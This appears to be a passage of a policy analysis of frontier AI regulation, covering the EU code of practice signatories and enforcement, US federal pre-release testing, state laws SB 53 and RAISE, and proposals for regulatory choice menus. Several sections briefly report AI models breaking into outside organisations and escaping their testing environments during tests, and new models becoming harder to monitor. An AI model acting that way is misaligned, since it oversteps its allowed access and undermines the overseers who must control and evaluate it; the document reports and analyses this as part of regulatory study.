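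The Commission says in its guidance that it will not necessarily treat signatories as breaking their commitments if they don't implement everything immediately. It will assume good faith and work with them. That was reasonable in August 2025, when the code was three weeks old and some cybersecurity measures would take time. But a signature reveals less about the developer the longer this leniency lasts.

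The right to withdraw is less dangerous here than in the SEC's programme for investment banks. A bank that left that programme would have escaped the SEC's supervision of its parent company, whereas an AI developer that withdraws from the code remains subject to the Act and probably attracts more attention. Revisions could be a weak point, because the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text. A developer that dislikes a stricter version could decline to sign it without the publicity of a formal withdrawal.

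### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 initial signatories (Kroet, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The table shows where the nine developers graded in the *AI Safety Index* stood on the code in September 2026, along with their overall scores in the index.

| Developer | Transparency and copyright chapters | Safety chapter | Safety index score (out of 4.3) |
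|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | 2.28 |
| Google (DeepMind) | Signed | Signed | 2.01 |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Not signed | Not signed | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Not signed | 0.87 |
| xAI | Not signed | Signed | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | 0.33 |

The list of full signatories has become shorter. In April 2026 the European Commission named 28 companies in addition to xAI. By 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began, it named 21, and the number was the same in September. AI Studio Delta had joined the list, and eight companies had left it: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

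The Commission gives no reason for the departures. The timing suggests some companies may have withdrawn before enforcement began. But the Commission lists only signatories that agree to appear, so a company could leave the list without leaving the code. Any company that might one day provide a general-purpose model can sign, so some of the eight may have dropped their plans or found that the Act didn't apply to them. None of the eight is a frontier developer, and every large company stayed, so we can infer very little about the most dangerous models from the loss of more than a quarter of the names.

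### What xAI's split signature shows

xAI signed the safety chapter and rejected the rest of the code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

If the code had been a single document, xAI might well have refused all of it. Outsiders could then have taken its refusal as a sign that it was hiding something about safety, even though it objected to other parts of the text.

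An invented example shows how much difference it can make to let developers sign chapters separately. Of 100 developers, 40 are risky. Half of the risky developers object to the safety chapter, and none of the safe ones do. A quarter of each group objects to the copyright chapter, for reasons unrelated to risk. If developers must sign the whole code or none of it, 25 risky developers and 15 safe ones refuse, so about 63% of those refusing are risky. If they can sign chapters separately, 20 developers refuse the safety chapter, and all of them are risky.

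A safe developer may still object to the safety chapter, and refusing the transparency chapter is also relevant to safety, because outsiders need documentation to judge a model's risks. But a regulator learns more from a developer's answer to each chapter than from one answer to the whole code.

xAI's signature isn't a sign of safety, since the company has one of the lowest scores in the index and got an F for current harms. Signing only the safety chapter also made it eligible for easier treatment on the subject where its record looks weakest. I wouldn't infer that this was the motive, but a careless developer would have good reason to make the same choice.

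### Meta's reasons for refusing

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). His reasons were that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*).

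Kaplan also pointed to a letter in which more than 40 of Europe's largest businesses asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act, according to LatestLY's *Meta Refuses To Sign EU's AI Code of Practice*.

The complaint about scope has some substance. Measure 8.3 of the code, for example, requires a healthy risk culture, which Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention. The code describes itself as guidance that creates no new obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, but that description doesn't settle the matter. A developer could reasonably think that it can satisfy the Act without following everything in the code, and the alternative route exists for developers that take this view.

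The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to accept, because refusing the code doesn't make the underlying duties any clearer. A developer that refuses has no agreed list of what it must do and has to persuade the AI Office that its own measures are enough. Meta may have worried, though, that regulators or courts would hold it to vague promises in the code, which would be a real drawback of signing.

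xAI's choice also tells us something about Meta's. Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone and didn't, so objections to the copyright and transparency chapters can't fully explain its refusal. It must have objected to something in the safety chapter or to endorsing the code at all. Kaplan's public statements fit either explanation.

Meta's refusal to sign matters more if its models have caught up with competitors'. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, though it published no benchmarks. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers can use the model through Meta's own services and that Meta plans to use it in the paid version of its Muse agent.

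Meta hasn't said whether it will publish Muse Wonder's weights, so how it will handle the model under EU law remains unclear. Constantin points out that Article 53 exempts providers of genuinely free and open models from some of the documentation requirements. However, that exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta claims, it almost certainly is one, and publishing the weights would not reduce Meta's obligations. Meta would also have to show, without relying on the code, that it meets the duties in Article 55.

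### Testing the explanations

Copyright exposure could explain xAI's choice, but not its competitors' choices. Google signed all three chapters even though its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained that departures from EU copyright law could hold back AI in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed in full, though both have faced copyright lawsuits. A developer with a lot to lose over training data may therefore either sign or refuse.

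Publishing open weights doesn't predict refusal either. Mistral, which is known for publishing its models' weights, signed the full code, while Meta hasn't signed even though it keeps the weights of its largest models private. The connection is more plausible for Chinese developers, which publish many of their weights. A company that lets anyone download its model and sells little in Europe has less use for the legal certainty that the code offers.

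Cost can't explain Meta's refusal to sign the code. The signatories include small European companies such as Pleias and LINAGORA, while Meta has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. xAI, which is also much smaller than Meta, signed the safety chapter, the most demanding one for a company that trains advanced models.

Political objections were common among the companies that signed. Mistral and other European companies had recently asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft said the Act needed simplifying. OpenAI was more positive, calling the code a workable way to meet EU rules as the company expanded in the region. Meta was therefore unusual in refusing to sign over such complaints. Its reluctance may extend beyond Europe, since Hale (2026) reported in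 *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing Meta to join voluntary US model reviews.

Political pressure also makes signatures less informative. The regulatory news service MLex reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If the accusation was even partly true, some companies signed to avoid trouble with the Commission rather than because they found the commitments easy to keep.

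None of the Chinese developers signed the code. This may be because of politics, because they do little business in Europe, or because they prefer guidance from their own government. Without a Chinese signatory for comparison, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

Developers' safety practices only weakly predict whether they signed the safety chapter. The five developers in the table that signed it average 1.59 on the index, compared with 0.89 for the four that didn't. If the nine scores were assigned to the developers at random, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 12% of the time. Most of the gap also disappears without the Chinese developers. Among the other six, only Meta refused the chapter, and it ranks fourth on the index, ahead of xAI and Mistral, which both signed.

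No single explanation fits all nine choices. The simplest is that most developers with a large business in Europe found signing convenient, whatever they thought of the Act, and that Meta did not. If so, the signatures would mostly be evidence about commercial and political strategy.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request.

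The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expected providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

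The European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced AI models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described these requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

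The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Since the public list contains only 21 signatories to the copyright chapter, at least ten of the recipients either hadn't signed it or had signed without being listed. This isn't evidence that the Commission singled out non-signatories, because it chose recipients for those omissions.

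Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received a request about safety, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Signatories have more opportunities for such contact, so this could be the lighter treatment the Commission promised them. But Virkkunen didn't connect it with signing or name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta has had to answer more questions than Google.

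The two companies known to have faced the most questions, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the code in full. After their models broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer, both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites Euronews. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

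Formal investigations may follow. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Signing clearly didn't protect OpenAI and Anthropic once the incidents became public, which is reassuring. But this is weaker evidence of how the AI Office treats signatories in general, because any developer would presumably face questions after a serious incident. A fair comparison would need a similar incident at a company that hadn't signed.

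The investigations could also fail for a reason unrelated to the code. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might still treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a developer could satisfy the Act by either route and still owe nothing for an accident in its own laboratory, however much damage it did outside.

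### Reliance on developers' own declarations

Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 to ask for full enforcement. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they complained that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing use and test results.

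The criticism applies to both routes, because signatories declare that they follow the code and non-signatories declare that their own measures are just as good. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, as enforcement approached, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. Such an account helps a regulator decide what to check, but it is still the company's description of its own work.

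Even an honest developer has to make judgements that affect its results. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, so it was unclear whether the model could have done it. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model was capable but unwilling.

Counting refusals as successes is the cautious choice, but the code doesn't require developers to make it. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. Counting refusals as successes gives a score of 70%, and counting them as failures gives 40%. If the threshold for stronger safeguards is 50%, the model crosses it only under the first method, so two developers with identical models could both follow the code and report opposite results.

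Martino Lena proposes a public list of the points where developers must make such judgements. Developers would record their decision at each one, so the AI Office could compare them and challenge the outliers. This seems a sensible and cheap improvement, though it would still depend on developers reporting their decisions truthfully. Hungary has proposed the more intrusive remedy of placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

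Mätzler reports that the AI Office can already get information from others through a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing. Evaluations by the office would be the most direct check, because it could run the same tests and count refusals the same way for every developer, whether or not the developer had signed.

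## US federal model reviews and state law

A developer that refuses to sign the EU's code of practice still has to obey the AI Act. The US has no equivalent federal law, so a developer can legally refuse to let the government test its models. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two new models, which gave every other developer a strong reason to cooperate. State laws in California and New York bind the largest developers, though California lets them choose how to meet one of their duties.

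### Voluntary testing and the June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models before release for dangers such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available to the government for this purpose since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access in May 2026, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on New York Times reporting.

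These agreements require less of developers than an outcome standard, a prescriptive control or a management-based rule does. The developer promises access, but its model doesn't have to pass any test.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to design a more formal process within 60 days. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can:

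- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. They are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still fit the wording. An earlier plan had allowed for 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Under later guidance, companies were to share models as close to public release as possible, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. That would leave little time to fix whatever the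 testers found.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the process covers, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore fall outside it. Coleman says the process also excludes all open models, meaning those that anyone can download and modify. Excluding them is odd in terms of risk, because a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it.

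CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the agencies finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Only the companies that may take part know the details, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

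There is a fair argument for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, but it doesn't justify hiding the rest of the framework. In *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complains that the public can't judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who is shaping the framework. Without a public list of members and what they agreed to, outsiders can't learn anything from a developer's decision to join, even if the government can.

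### How Anthropic lost two models

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its more capable Mythos 5, a week after Trump signed the order. On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, so it had to shut the models down for everybody.

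The department did this with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that tells a company it needs a licence for particular exports. According to ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, the department apparently sent the letter after Amazon's chief executive called the government about a way to bypass the model's safeguards.

To relaunch Fable 5, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with officials on protocols, and make the model's filters block dangerous cyber requests more aggressively. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, but Mythos 5 returned only for some American organisations.

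On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the request as pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had been planning open access. OpenAI released the models more widely on 9 July, the day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider launch.

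### Licensing in practice

The June order states that it doesn't authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that creating one would have required authority from an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. He says the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that the export controls show other developers what may happen if they ignore a request. His think tank opposes the administration, but he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

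*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, discusses what the secrecy leaves unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether a participant can also share its models with foreign governments. A licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal. A developer under this framework may have neither, so it can't easily work out what would satisfy the government, and the safest course is to agree to whatever officials ask.

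"Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened in June, when OpenAI waited for approval that no law required. I'm less sure it describes the system since August, because the evidence is limited to one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch, and the framework that might answer the question is secret.

The federal government is a large customer, and an article in Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* argues that its procurement could impose the licensing mandate that the order disclaims. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, in the newsletter hightechir, argues that the framework's own incentives push developers to join, and points to the government's role in choosing trusted partners.

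### Meta, the last holdout

By late June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without a testing agreement. The administration was pressing it by email to submit its models, according to the New York Times report that Stanciuc summarises. Reuters notes in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) that the story came from four unnamed people. Meta had not confirmed what the emails said.

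*US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) describes tense negotiations between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department. A headline in Hale quotes a hope to "sign the agreement soon". So Meta had apparently not rejected testing altogether, and the two sides may have been arguing about terms.

Meta then cooperated more with the government. According to the AI Now Institute, it attended the 4 August meeting at which officials went through the draft framework. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, joined the White House pact in September. It is unclear whether Meta ever signed the separate agreement with CAISI that was disputed in June.

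Meta refused the EU code but let METR study its most capable internal models. Its delay therefore fits a company that dislikes commitments to governments at least as well as one that fears what testing would reveal.

The summer's incidents don't distinguish Meta from other developers either. Coleman reports that models from all three companies escaped their testing environments, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been submitting models the longest.

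### Why joining under pressure says little

Suppose that joining a testing scheme earns any developer $5 million in goodwill. Joining costs a safe developer $2 million and a risky one $30 million, mostly because testers are more likely to find a problem that delays the risky developer's launch. Without pressure to join, the safe developer joins and the risky one refuses, so their choices distinguish them.

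If a developer outside the scheme has a 10% chance of a withdrawal order that would cost it $400 million, and joining removes this risk, then joining is worth another $40 million. The risky developer now gains a net $15 million by joining, so both types join and the government can't tell them apart.

The pressure works only if developers believe that joining protects them, and Anthropic's experience gave them some reason to doubt it. Anthropic had cooperated with federal testers for about two years when the Commerce Department acted, while Meta, the holdout, only got emails. If joining cut the chance of a withdrawal order from 10% to 8%, it would be worth only $8 million more, and the risky developer would refuse again. OpenAI's experience was more encouraging, because cooperating before launch meant that it faced a 13-day delay and never had to take a model away from paying customers.

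When a developer joined is therefore more informative than whether it joined. OpenAI and Anthropic joined in 2024, when refusing would probably have had few consequences for them. Almost any developer could sign an agreement after 12 June 2026. Even the early agreements are only modest evidence, because both companies also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

Refusal can still be evidence of risk when nearly every developer joins. If 5% of risky developers refuse despite pressure to join and only 2% of safe ones do, a refusal raises the estimated chance that a developer is risky. But with so few refusers, a handful with unrelated objections can change how strongly refusal indicates risk.

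When a developer refuses, a regulator would learn more by asking what it objects to. An objection to how trade secrets are handled reveals something quite different about a developer than a refusal to allow tests for cyberattacks. The government presumably knows which terms Meta resisted, but nobody has published them, so outsiders can learn much less from Meta's delay.

A developer that joins can also still choose what to submit. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, warns about undisclosed models, which companies have finished training and use internally, and which are more capable than anything the public has seen. The June framework covers models that a developer plans to release, so a developer could take part fully and still keep its most dangerous work from the testers, which would be moral hazard rather than adverse selection.

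### The September pact

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a fairly direct response to the summer's break-ins.

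Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny. It names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as signatories to the pledge. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) adds Nvidia and Anthropic, and stresses that the pledge has no legal force. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* also describes the safety standards as voluntary.

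It matters who chooses the auditors, what they can see and whether they publish, but the White House's announcement to reporters did not include these details. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members. The White House was also considering whether to make the pact binding, according to Open Magazine.

As described, the audit standard is weak because it is based on the developer's own intentions, which makes the commitment closer to a management-based rule than an outcome standard. A system can work exactly as intended and still be dangerous, for example if its designers meant to build a very good hacking tool and sell it widely. Auditors would still have had something to report in July, when OpenAI's agents did things their designers plainly hadn't intended.

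Outsiders can learn almost nothing about a company's risk from whether it signed. Anthropic and xAI both signed, though they were at opposite ends of the five American developers in the *AI Safety Index*. The pact resembles Responsible Care more than a test of individual companies, since the whole industry needed to repair its reputation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Some signatories also valued the president's goodwill for its own sake. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025.

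Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more hopeful, regarding the pact as in many ways a positive step and a path towards a standard for self-regulation. The pact could become such a standard if the auditors published their findings and a bad report had consequences for the developer. The chemical industry took about 15 years to get from its first code to compulsory outside certification.

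### California's federal route

California's SB 53, by contrast, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It lets them choose only how they report critical safety incidents.

Under the ordinary procedure, a developer reports an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The alternative is to declare to the office that it will comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the office has designated. To be eligible, a federal document must meet two conditions:

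- Its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. The reports don't have to go to California.
- Its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

A developer that makes the declaration counts as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If it fails to meet the federal rules, it violates California law. Federal guidance documents are not normally binding, so a developer that chose one would make it enforceable against itself. The developer can later withdraw the declaration and return to the state procedure.

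It is unclear whether California has designated any federal document, but neither of the new federal arrangements is a promising candidate. The June order is about access to models before release and contains no duty to report incidents. Even if the secret framework contains one, California could hardly hold developers to a text that its courts and citizens can't read. The September pact reportedly promises audits and controls, but not incident reports. Without a designated document, developers have only one reporting route, so their use of it can't reveal anything about them.

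If the federal route opens, it will suit developers that already report to the federal government and don't want to prepare a second set of documents. A developer that hopes to conceal incidents might also prefer it, because California may never see the reports and would find it harder to notice a missing one. If, for example, California would discover 80% of unreported incidents under its own procedure and 40% under the federal route, switching would lower the expected penalty for each hidden incident by at most $400,000, since the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue above $500 million, convenience and publicity would probably matter more.

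SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the June framework appears to miss. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. Developers write these summaries themselves, but the state at least learns that such models are in use.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been close to an outcome standard, and the state could have challenged a developer's judgement about an actual release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text much closer to SB 53.

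The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It still differs from California's law. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

| | What the developer must do | Who checks | What a developer risks by falling short |
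|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Give access to models before release | CAISI and security agencies | No set penalty, but possible export controls or lost contracts |
| September pact | Keep internal controls and work with auditors | Auditors | Bad publicity |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow its own framework, and report incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
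| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow its own framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A large developer that does business in both California and New York has to satisfy both laws. It will probably write one framework and report every incident on New York's timetable, so California's longer deadline will make little difference to it. Participation doesn't distinguish safe developers from risky ones in either state, because both laws make the main duties compulsory. The contents of a developer's framework may be more informative.

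### Who would gain from a single federal law

OpenAI has proposed replacing the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan, which it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would write the main state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then bar states from regulating separately. CAISI would become the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models.

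Any developer that operates nationally would save money by following one set of rules, and safe and risky developers would save about equally. Support for the plan is therefore poor evidence that a developer is risky. A developer has more reason to support it if it expects federal officials to be friendlier than California's, and California is now suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI made its proposal in June, before the break-in, so it can't have been trying to escape that lawsuit.

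Anthropic has more to fear from exclusive federal regulation. The Defense Department has been fighting the company in court since February over whether it is a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department was able to take its best models off the market in an afternoon. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point, however well intended, will become a tool of political power. If so, a careful developer on bad terms with the president could reasonably prefer fifty state regulators to a single federal one, even though compliance would cost more.

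## Proposals to give AI developers a choice of regime

Most of the choices AI developers have today exist because a government wanted to spare them paperwork or couldn't compel them. Some economists and policy writers want to offer choices deliberately. They hope that developers will reveal how risky they are by what they pick, or that competing regulators will find better ways to check developers.

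### Fryer's two tracks

In March 2026 the Harvard economist Roland Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, proposed two tracks for AI companies. On the first, a company gives a certified auditor full access and has fewer rules to follow in return. On the second, it keeps its affairs private but is strictly liable, which means it pays for any harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The penalties match the full cost to society. A safe company should choose the first track because it has little to fear from an auditor, while a risky one should prefer the second.

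Fryer thinks existing AI laws can backfire. He reports working with companies that stopped using hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, although the algorithms had selected candidates more on merit than people did.

The theory behind such menus comes largely from two papers. Baron and Myerson (1982) studied how to regulate a monopoly whose costs the regulator doesn't know. Laffont and Tirole (1986) added that the firm can cut its costs through effort the regulator doesn't see. In Laffont and Tirole's solution, a low-cost firm picks a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves, while a high-cost firm picks a contract that reimburses more of its spending. The regulator has to leave the low-cost firm some extra profit, because otherwise that firm would pretend to have high costs.

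Fryer's tracks have to meet similar conditions:

- The audit track must cost the safe developer less than the liability track.
- The liability track must cost the risky developer less than the audit track.
- Each developer's intended track must cost it less than its business earns, or it will leave the market.

The first two conditions together imply that being risky must raise a developer's costs more under the audit than under liability. In case (a) of the cost model at the start, the outcome standard attracted the safe firm because the alternative cost every firm the same. Fryer's menu instead uses liability to attract the risky firm, so the audit has to be very costly for a developer with something to hide.

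The third condition is less absolute. If a developer does society more harm than its products are worth, strict liability should drive it out. But a regulator that sets the penalties too high would also drive out developers worth keeping.

### When the tracks separate developers

In this invented example, amounts are in millions of dollars a year. As before, the safe developer has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 of harm in a year, and the risky one has a 5% chance. The liability track costs each developer 5 to run plus its expected harm, which comes to 15 for the safe developer and 55 for the risky one.

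The audit track costs 8 and carries no strict liability. If the auditor finds a serious hidden danger, fines and delays cost the developer 200. Suppose first that the auditor catches 90% of risky developers and never accuses a safe one. The risky developer's expected cost on the audit track is then 188. Both businesses earn more than 55, so neither leaves.

| Case | Audit track, safe | Audit track, risky | Liability track, safe | Liability track, risky | Result |
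|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor catches 90% | 8 | 188 | 15 | 55 | They separate |
| Auditor catches 20% | 8 | 48 | 15 | 55 | Both take the audit |
| Auditor catches 90%, assets of 400 | 8 | 188 | 9 | 25 | They separate, but the risky one underpays |
| Auditor catches 90%, assets of 200 | 8 | 188 | 7 | 15 | Both take liability |

With a fine of 200, separation fails when the auditor catches fewer than 23.5% of risky developers, because the expected fine is then less than the 47 that a risky developer saves by leaving the liability track. If the fine were 60, the auditor would have to catch 78%.

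Raising the fine can drive safe developers out of the audit track if auditors sometimes accuse them falsely. The safe developer saves only 7 by choosing the audit, so at a fine of 200 it will leave if the chance of a false accusation is above 3.5%. With these track costs, keeping safe developers in the audit track and risky ones out requires an auditor that is about seven times as likely to penalise a risky developer as a safe one, whatever the fine. Nobody has measured how often AI auditors would penalise either type. METR's assessment of Anthropic fell well short of the full transparency that Fryer's audit track requires.

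Audit accuracy also affects how developers behave after choosing a regime. A developer on the audit track that lets its risk rise from 1% to 5% can expect to pay another 180 if the auditor catches 90% of such cases, but only 40 if it catches 20%. If the developer can hide the change until after the next audit, it pays nothing in the meantime.

The last two rows of the table show cases where the worst harm exceeds the developer's assets, which limits liability much as a legal cap on penalties would. With assets of 400, the risky developer still reveals that it is risky by choosing liability, but its expected payments are only 20 a year, against expected harm of 50. With assets below 300, even the safe developer finds liability cheaper than being audited. Compulsory insurance could cover the shortfall, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that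 major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

Fryer's menu also depends on developers knowing how risky they are, though Fryer concedes that some don't, such as start-ups still learning how their own systems behave. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability x that it is the risky type. It expects to pay 8 + 180x on the audit track and 15 + 40x on the liability track, so it chooses the audit only if x is below 5%. A safe developer that thinks there is a 10% chance it is risky will therefore choose liability, while a risky developer that is sure it is safe will choose the audit.

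An accurate auditor would catch most overconfident developers, so the public would still be fairly well protected. But the protection would come from the audit, and the choice of track would mostly show how confident each developer was. This seems to me the most serious of the three problems for frontier AI, because better enforcement doesn't solve it.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers and users. The government would set the results it wants, and each firm covered would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed company of its choice. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would presumably be one of the firms buying these services.

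The required result can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. A private regulator decides how to achieve it. For example, one that specialised in banks could build software that regularly samples their transactions and tests their AI systems.

Hadfield and Clark think governments can't write technical rules fast enough, and that industry standards bodies shouldn't decide questions of public values, such as what counts as discrimination. Some of those bodies' standards are also hard for the public to read. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO, the international standards organisation, had produced by summer 2022, and the licence stopped them from sharing copies.

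Every firm in a covered industry has to take part, so joining doesn't show whether a firm is careful. The selection problem arises instead in the choice of regulator. A careless developer will look for a lenient one, and a private regulator that depends on fees has a reason to be lenient, as the chemical trade association did when it avoided expelling members. Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit the private regulators against the required results, so a lenient regulator whose clients do badly should lose its licence.

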